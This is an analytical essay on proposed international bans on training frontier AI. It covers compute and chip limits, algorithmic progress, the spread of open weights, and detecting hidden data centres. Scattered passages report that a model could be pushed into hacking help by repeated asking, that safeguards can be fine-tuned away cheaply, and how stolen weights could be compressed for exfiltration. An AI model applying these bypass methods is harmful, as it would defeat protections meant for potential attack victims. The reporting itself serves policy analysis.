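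Under the Scher draft, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would submit their code, open their training data to inspectors and use only techniques on an approved list. They would also need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, even if the developer were a French company. The fifteen-member version is less strict, since it treats thirty days without a reply from the agency as consent unless the agency asks for more time.

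The draft also limits hardware. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could stay in place, remain privately owned and keep running existing models. The agency would track new chips from the factory, and the council could cap the number made each year.

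The chip limit is meant to make the compute limits hard to break in secret. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job achieves roughly half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, taking about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues give half those times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic. It is twice as fast, and the draft counts 8-bit operations in full. On either assumption, someone with unmonitored chips could easily pass the lower line but would need years to pass the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the upper line in under six hours.

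### How long the numbers would last

Those numbers suit the training methods of 2025. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and Barnett reports estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. If the compute needed for a capability is *C* today and falls by a factor of *r* each year, it drops below a limit *L* after log(*C*/*L*) ÷ log(*r*) years.

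A capability that needs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, about as much as DeepSeek-R1 used, would pass under the upper line if that requirement fell 4-fold and under the lower one if it fell 400-fold. The table shows how long that takes at five published rates. The slowest comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. The others come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives two rates calculated from the same data.

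| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 10²⁴ FLOP after | Below 10²² FLOP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 15 months | 5.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 6 months | 2.2 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 4 months | 18 months |

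By the same formula, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP, near today's frontier, would fall below the upper line in about four years at the slowest rate and in just over a year at the fastest.

Governments could keep lowering the limits. Miotti's draft relies on this and provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review them. At the 3-fold rate, the conference would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep it equally strict. At the 60-fold rate, the limit would be badly out of date by the time the delegates met.

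The chip limit would have to fall as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at a 3-fold annual rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a treaty's initial limit of 16 chips would need to drop to about five after a year and about one after two and a half years. At the 60-fold rate, it would reach a single chip in about eight months. Inspectors would then be looking for individual computers. Scher and colleagues say this may be impossible, and would be wrong even if possible.

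### Why the estimates differ so much

Ho and colleagues measured pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the gains from later stages. He also asked how quickly other developers catch up once one has reached a given capability, rather than how quickly better methods advance the frontier.

Developers who are behind can catch up more easily because they can learn from the leader. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation, as Epoch AI notes. Researchers usually count only the compute used for the small model, so part of the measured saving comes from leaving out the compute already used for the larger one.

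Under a ban, developers could still distil existing models, so those models' capabilities might well keep getting cheaper at something like the speed the 60-fold figure implies. But nobody could distil a superintelligence, because none exists. For capabilities that no model has yet, the slower estimates are probably a better guide.

The data are also thin. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests that researchers use to compare them. At each of a series of test scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for the least compute. Some lines had only two points. The yearly improvement ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold depending on the score, with a median of 16-fold. The 60-fold figure is an average that used weights Scher chose himself.

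A commenter on the forum LessWrong blamed the high result on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher removed them and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median. The commenter withdrew the claim but still preferred the median, which one unusual model can't shift much. Scher's own best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The author at Epoch AI guesses 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold.

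A comparison of two Chinese models suggests the faster figures could be right. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute. Scher estimates that training the newer model took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the draft's upper threshold. But its answers are much longer, so some of the computation moved from training to use.

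Researchers also disagree about whether the savings would continue if nobody could train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared old and new designs in small training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their figure for the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 as 6,930-fold, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. On this view, most of the apparent progress came from using a few good ideas in larger and larger runs.

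If that is right, a compute limit alone would slow algorithmic progress. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*, the quality of the algorithms times the training compute, so better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only until *A* equals *T*. With compute frozen, capability would then stall at *T*², however much the algorithms improved. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because large runs were available. Under a ban, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

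This is the best evidence that a compute limit could last without any limits on research, but I would not rely on it heavily. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at or below 10¹⁸ FLOP, at most a millionth of the proposed limit, and did not test the effect of better training data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, in smaller and cheaper models, which a ban would still allow.

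### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes compute limits obsolete. Their draft covers better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered small clusters, more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. The agency would classify each kind of work as controlled (allowed under supervision) or prohibited. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research, and punish those who carried it out. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

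The compute needed to reach a given level of performance could fall in sudden jumps as well as steadily. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at their average rate. Another jump like that could arrive with little warning. An approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute from the start. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to limit some research for any halt longer than a few months, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse.

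Many scientists would object to a treaty that punishes people for teaching an idea. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think the other limits would fail without it. They point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

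Scher and colleagues also list the American export rules on encryption as a precedent, an awkward choice because determined users obtained strong encryption anyway. They acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures. Nuclear secrecy also began inside a wartime military project, whereas AI researchers have published openly for decades. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, but they think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, so governments could keep track of many of them through interviews and whistleblowers.

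A researcher might also struggle to tell what the rules forbid. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence and permits work on specific applications, but the same paper can fall into both categories. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about machine translation. An official applying the draft that year might well have approved it as a translation tool without seeing how much it would advance AI. A standard strict enough to block it would also have blocked a great deal of ordinary research.

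Under the proposal, the agency would rule on doubtful cases and redraw the boundary as the field changes. This is practical, but it gives a body that answers to two governments wide discretion over science. The authors hope the restriction will be narrow, but say it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also say their definition of AI may be too wide and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers and image recognition.

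Besides preventing the next generation of chatbots, the ban would slow progress in the medical and scientific fields it permits, because better general methods improve their tools too. More efficient chips would save electricity, but the draft prohibits research on them, partly because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's AI and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies giving up these benefits. That argument will not persuade readers who think the chance is much lower, such as one in a million.

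The authors acknowledge other weaknesses. The plan would give up the American lead in AI, and its thresholds are guesses. Governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers, although the authors think a private company with sole control of a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. A few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach without anyone noticing, and users might find ways of prompting an old model that make it much more capable. The authors believe the agreement would have been enough in 2025 but might not be if governments wait.

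Their research limits also depend on people doing the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. Less than a year later, "Pacing the Frontier" said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Barnett accepts that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the work. Governments would then have to control what existing models were used for, including on clusters of only a few chips.

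## How models and know-how spread

To control what people do with existing models, governments would have to know who has them. A company can count the customers of a model it keeps on its own servers, but a published model may be on anyone's computer. Thieves can also take weights, and even if a company guards its weights well, rivals can still gain its know-how by training on its model's answers, reading its papers or hiring its staff. These kinds of spread are the factual basis of the "too late" claim, but they differ a good deal in how fast they happen and whether anyone can reverse them.

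### Published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away the finished model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models. They are popular partly because they are cheaper, and most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model available.

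Anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is released, and users soon modify it. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and its users were increasingly posting altered versions of existing ones. If a developer wanted to withdraw a model, Hugging Face could remove every identical file and still miss versions that someone had trained further, because their weights would differ from the original's. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They also doubt that licences help much. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

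A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban customers and fix weak safeguards. It loses these controls when it publishes the model's weights. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, but complied when the testers asked again a few times. Users can also train the refusals away in minutes with a few dozen examples.

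Defenders of open weights answer that the same models also help the victims of attacks. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly excludes open ones.

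### Making a model and running one

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Thirteen Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold such a model, as can eight Nvidia H200s, which have more memory and the same computing power.

This is a problem for the Scher draft, which would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, enough to run any open model now available. Scher and his colleagues accept this because they don't consider today's models catastrophically dangerous. Barnett thinks that if someone published such a dangerous model, people could very likely run it on an unmonitored cluster, so it would be far easier never to train it.

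Lowering the limit would help only for a while. Users can store each weight with fewer bits, and developers keep producing smaller models that do the work of older large ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Running costs have also fallen. AISI estimated that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

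A few chips can run only a limited number of copies of a model at once. That might be enough for a criminal gang, but a project that used AI systems to do the work of thousands of researchers would need a large data centre, which is easier to find.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything a download would provide. At a gigabit per second, one terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer. Some companies therefore limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold their models, as Anthropic said it was doing in May 2025. However, Davis Brown and colleagues reported in 2026 that a thief could compress the files between 16-fold and 100-fold with little loss, which would cut the copying time from months to days.

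Theft can require little skill, as in two older leaks by people who already had permission to use the files. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early testing.

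A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft would add one new owner rather than thousands. The victim might still be unable to undo the theft. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even if the developer has deleted them all, it may not be able to prove this to a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. This also limits what a treaty could guarantee about closed models, because Anthropic and OpenAI can switch a model off but could not easily convince Beijing that no copy remained.

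### Training on a model's answers

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. In early 2025 a Stanford-led group trained an open model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the result beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. If the chips ran at half their rated speed, the training used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the level at which the Scher draft would require permission.

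The low cost is a little misleading, because Alibaba had already spent much more to train the model the Stanford group started with. Distillation works best for a developer that already has a strong model to improve.

Companies have accused one another of doing this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and its accusation is not proof, nor does the number of exchanges show how much they gained. Closing the accounts would not recover the answers already collected. If the companies then published models trained on those answers, the copied abilities would be public too.

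It is also unclear how completely distillation copies a model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The article suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed the American models. That would make sense if Kimi K3 had learned from the answers of American models, whose developers rarely let them demonstrate advanced hacking, but the test cannot confirm it.

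### Papers and people

Published research spreads methods, but using them still takes chips and data. Sometimes knowing that a method exists is enough for others to work it out. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and a description of its training. Other groups were reproducing parts of the method within weeks.

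SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a recurring cycle in which a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then its rivals work out what it did, replicate it and close the gap. Secrecy lengthens the cycle. Governments cannot withdraw a paper that thousands of people have read, but they could discourage the publication of new ones. Barnett notes that leading companies still publish ways of training across scattered clusters, research that a ban would probably need to restrict.

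Employees who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. Shengjia Zhao, who signed "Pacing the Frontier" as Meta's chief scientist, had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI until mid-2025. Yao Shunyu also left OpenAI, and in December 2025 Tencent made him its chief AI scientist. Seven months later a Tencent model was among the five most used on OpenRouter, though outsiders cannot tell how much he contributed to it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing documents about chips and AI data centres to help companies in China.

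Researchers' moves between countries may matter less than they once did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. China would have kept most of the necessary expertise even if the United States had stopped every researcher from leaving.

Researchers would keep their knowledge under a ban, and those who wanted to continue might move to a country that refused to join, where nobody could interview them about their work. Barnett mentions this danger but thinks other governments might notice if several leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme.

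### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared models using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which that model would have matched the leading one. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results and counted the open model as a match if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

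That rule is generous to open models. If an open model has to score higher outright, the average lag grows from four months to six. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Both of those appeared in mid-November, so on scores alone Kimi was about five months behind. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This also suggests that four months understates the lag.

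AISI tested models' cyber skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, in fields such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at its release.

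AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used fewer networks, and because a model that stops partway may either lack a hacking skill or have lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. AISI didn't optimize its setup for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI has since published results from its own cyber index and from a test of how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

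| Measurement | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, general index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
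| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On AISI's tests, it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025, but on Epoch AI's general index, it has widened slightly from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

The true gap is probably larger than most of these figures. Open developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It adds that outside companies hosting the open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the difference. Leading companies also have unreleased models, which public comparisons can't include.

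Even a short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" on cyber than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open model at its release. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

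### Would the gap last under a ban?

Critics conclude from these figures that if the public gets every frontier capability within a year and nobody can take it back, restricting the leading companies can only delay its spread. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes this argument about hacking. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies that keeping powerful offensive tools from malicious users is no longer possible, "because the genie is out of the bottle". Others extend the argument to a ban on training, which is not Uren's subject.

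Supporters of a ban reply that open developers follow the most advanced models, and a ban would stop those models from advancing further. Whether this works depends on which developers the ban requires to stop.

If the ban covered everyone and capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the Scher draft, open developers would also have to stop training runs as large as their recent ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, Z.ai 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2. These developers could still improve their existing models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and claimed large gains in coding and cybersecurity, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). With such improvements and distillation, open models would probably approach the best closed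 models still available to customers. The ban would hold back new capabilities, but most of the capabilities that companies already sold would reach the public.

The reply is much weaker if only the American companies stop. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. At their current pace, Chinese developers would match the best American models within about a year and could then pass them. They might well slow down at that point, because they would have no better model to distil and no new breakthroughs to copy. They also have fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

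Measurements of how far other developers lag behind the leaders cannot show how much those developers would slow if the leaders stopped, because all the measurements come from a period when the leaders kept advancing. The slowdown could be smaller because DeepSeek has produced advances of its own and researchers barred from working in California could move. A halt by the United States alone would probably delay AI progress somewhat, but it would not set the limit of what AI can do.

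The lag also limits how late a ban can start. If a closed model became able to automate AI research, open-model developers might need four months to a year to match it. A ban on all developers that began within that time could prevent them from training an equivalent, provided nobody stole the original and the company stopped selling access that others could use to distill it. Once an equivalent was public, people could use it to continue the research on computers that inspectors had not listed.

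### The Open-Weight Paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that closing models moves the danger somewhere harder to see. He starts from the premise that most countries cannot train a leading model. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI chips. Open models let countries that cannot train their own adapt AI to their needs without sending their data abroad. If access closed and nothing replaced it, he expects users would turn to informal copies, foreign cloud companies and suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators.

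His evidence for this is indirect. He cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Both show people evading restrictions, but not restrictions on publishing weights. A restriction that some people evade can also still usefully reduce the number of people who have a dangerous tool.

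Gomes also argues that restriction does not address the main weakness of AI safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through the retraining service that OpenAI sold to customers. So keeping weights secret does not by itself make a model safe. But OpenAI could change or withdraw that service, an option that the publisher of an open model does not have.

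He would put the controls in the chips. Designers have proposed adding a tamper-proof processor that could certify, for example, that a training run stayed below a given number of FLOP, without revealing anything else about it. Gomes suggests starting with a signed record of every large training run, a lock that ties the most capable models to approved machines, and regular check-ins. Chips that missed a check-in would run at reduced performance. These rules would not limit what anyone trains, though governments could agree to tighten them later.

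Old chips without such controls would keep working for years. Gomes compares this to the ozone treaty, which allowed a long transition while new production met stricter standards. The comparison works for the chips, which wear out, but not for the model weights already in circulation. Anyone with uncontrolled chips could run those weights for as long as the hardware lasted.

Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He also accepts that governments could abuse chip controls to monitor legitimate research or favour particular companies. He wants several countries to approve any shutdown, and independent auditors to see a record of each one. Most of his argument is compatible with a ban on large training runs, because it would also depend on controlling chips. His plan would need the cooperation of essentially two companies, Nvidia, which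 designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them.

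## Whether a secret project would be found

Chips are the only ingredient of advanced AI that people cannot download. A factory has to make each chip, and the chip's owner has to house, power and cool it. A columnist at TechCentral.ie concludes that governments cannot stop people from writing code, but could stop them from training models by cutting off their supply of chips. Most plans for a ban rest on this conclusion.

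Few companies can make these chips. The table covers the supply chain from the machines that print the circuits to the companies that rent out finished chips. It combines supplier counts from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) with market shares from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

| Stage | What happens there | Suppliers |
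|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest circuits | ASML alone |
| Chip factories | Machines etch the most advanced processors | Almost entirely TSMC |
| Memory | Factories make the fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Machines join processor and memory | TSMC, with no rival at similar scale |
| Chip design | Engineers lay out the processor | Nvidia, with at least 80 percent of the market |
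| Cloud computing | Companies rent out chips in data centres | The three largest have over 60 percent |

This concentration may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

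The finished chips are concentrated too. According to the UN panel, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 percent and all other countries had 10 percent. These figures leave out clusters that outsiders don't know about. An Epoch AI survey of 500 clusters found the same shares in 2025, and Epoch estimated that it covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) therefore goes beyond the panel's data when it says the two countries have about 90 percent of the compute that trains the most capable systems. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the number of countries with data centres for advanced AI development at 32, so inspectors would at least have a limited number to visit.

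### Counting the chips already sold

A country joining an agreement would declare its chips, and the other members would compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from the outside, traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unexplained after more work.

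The AI Futures Project is more optimistic in Plan A, its proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. The group estimates that it could find 98.5 percent of existing chips using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to *Introducing Plan A* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The other 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips. If they were all H100s in one place, running at half their rated speed, they would pass the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP, near today's frontier, in about eight days.

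Even if inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to identify the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large buildings. Under an agreement, inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says governments could start this immediately. But they would have to tell their rivals how much computing power they have and where it is, which would help those rivals plan to sabotage or bomb it.

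A chip that reported its own location would reveal less. Servers around the world would each time how long the chip took to send back a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a server's request puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Anyone who extracted the secret key that the chip signs with could make a chip in one country appear to be in another, so engineers would first have to make chips much harder to tamper with.

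### Tracking new chips

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would order companies in the chip supply chain to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every chip from the factory to a monitored data centre would work today. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, because only a few factories make the chips.

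The record of American export controls, which have restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since 2022, suggests that such tracking does not work well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is scattered and smugglers hide their sales. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that stopping export-control evasion and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

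Even TSMC, the industry's narrowest bottleneck, has let restricted chips through. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a TSMC processor inside, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors, apparently for an intermediary. Each of Huawei's best chips uses two, so this was enough for about a million chips.

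Estimates of China's own production vary almost as much. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly equal to 470,000 H100s in raw speed. The first figure is an estimate from an official defending the controls, and the second is a plan. To count the chips actually made, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. They would then learn how many usable chips each production line makes, which China has strong military and commercial reasons to keep secret.

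Export controls test tracking under harsher conditions than a treaty would, because China does not want to enforce American law but would have promised to enforce the treaty. However, the other members would need tracking mainly in case China broke that promise, and they would then depend on inspectors and on suppliers outside China. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible for now. They expect this to change if a dangerous model comes to need so little computation that simpler chips are enough.

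### Searching for undeclared sites

How easily a search could find a hidden data centre depends mainly on its size. For each site, the table shows what outsiders could see, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long a forbidden training run would take, again assuming the chips run at half their rated speed.

| H100s | Power | What outsiders could see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
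|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 63 years |

Satellites work best for the two larger sizes, and they can be used without any government's permission. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower could make it stand out, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap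 and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips, and large ones within days or weeks.

Electricity records can narrow the search, because AI data centres draw power steadily through the day and night. But so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and by an older estimate there are between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so the records would produce a list of suspects. Investigators need the utility's cooperation to get the records, which would also show a foreign government which factories in a country were busy.

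These methods assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They don't give a probability of finding one, because nobody can work out from public information what intelligence agencies can detect by combining methods.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests some further sources of evidence. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a data centre that isn't on any list. Inspectors could also check a building's plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

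People who know about a secret project may reveal it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) ranks informants first among the ways of exposing one. He suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. He also suggests paying informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

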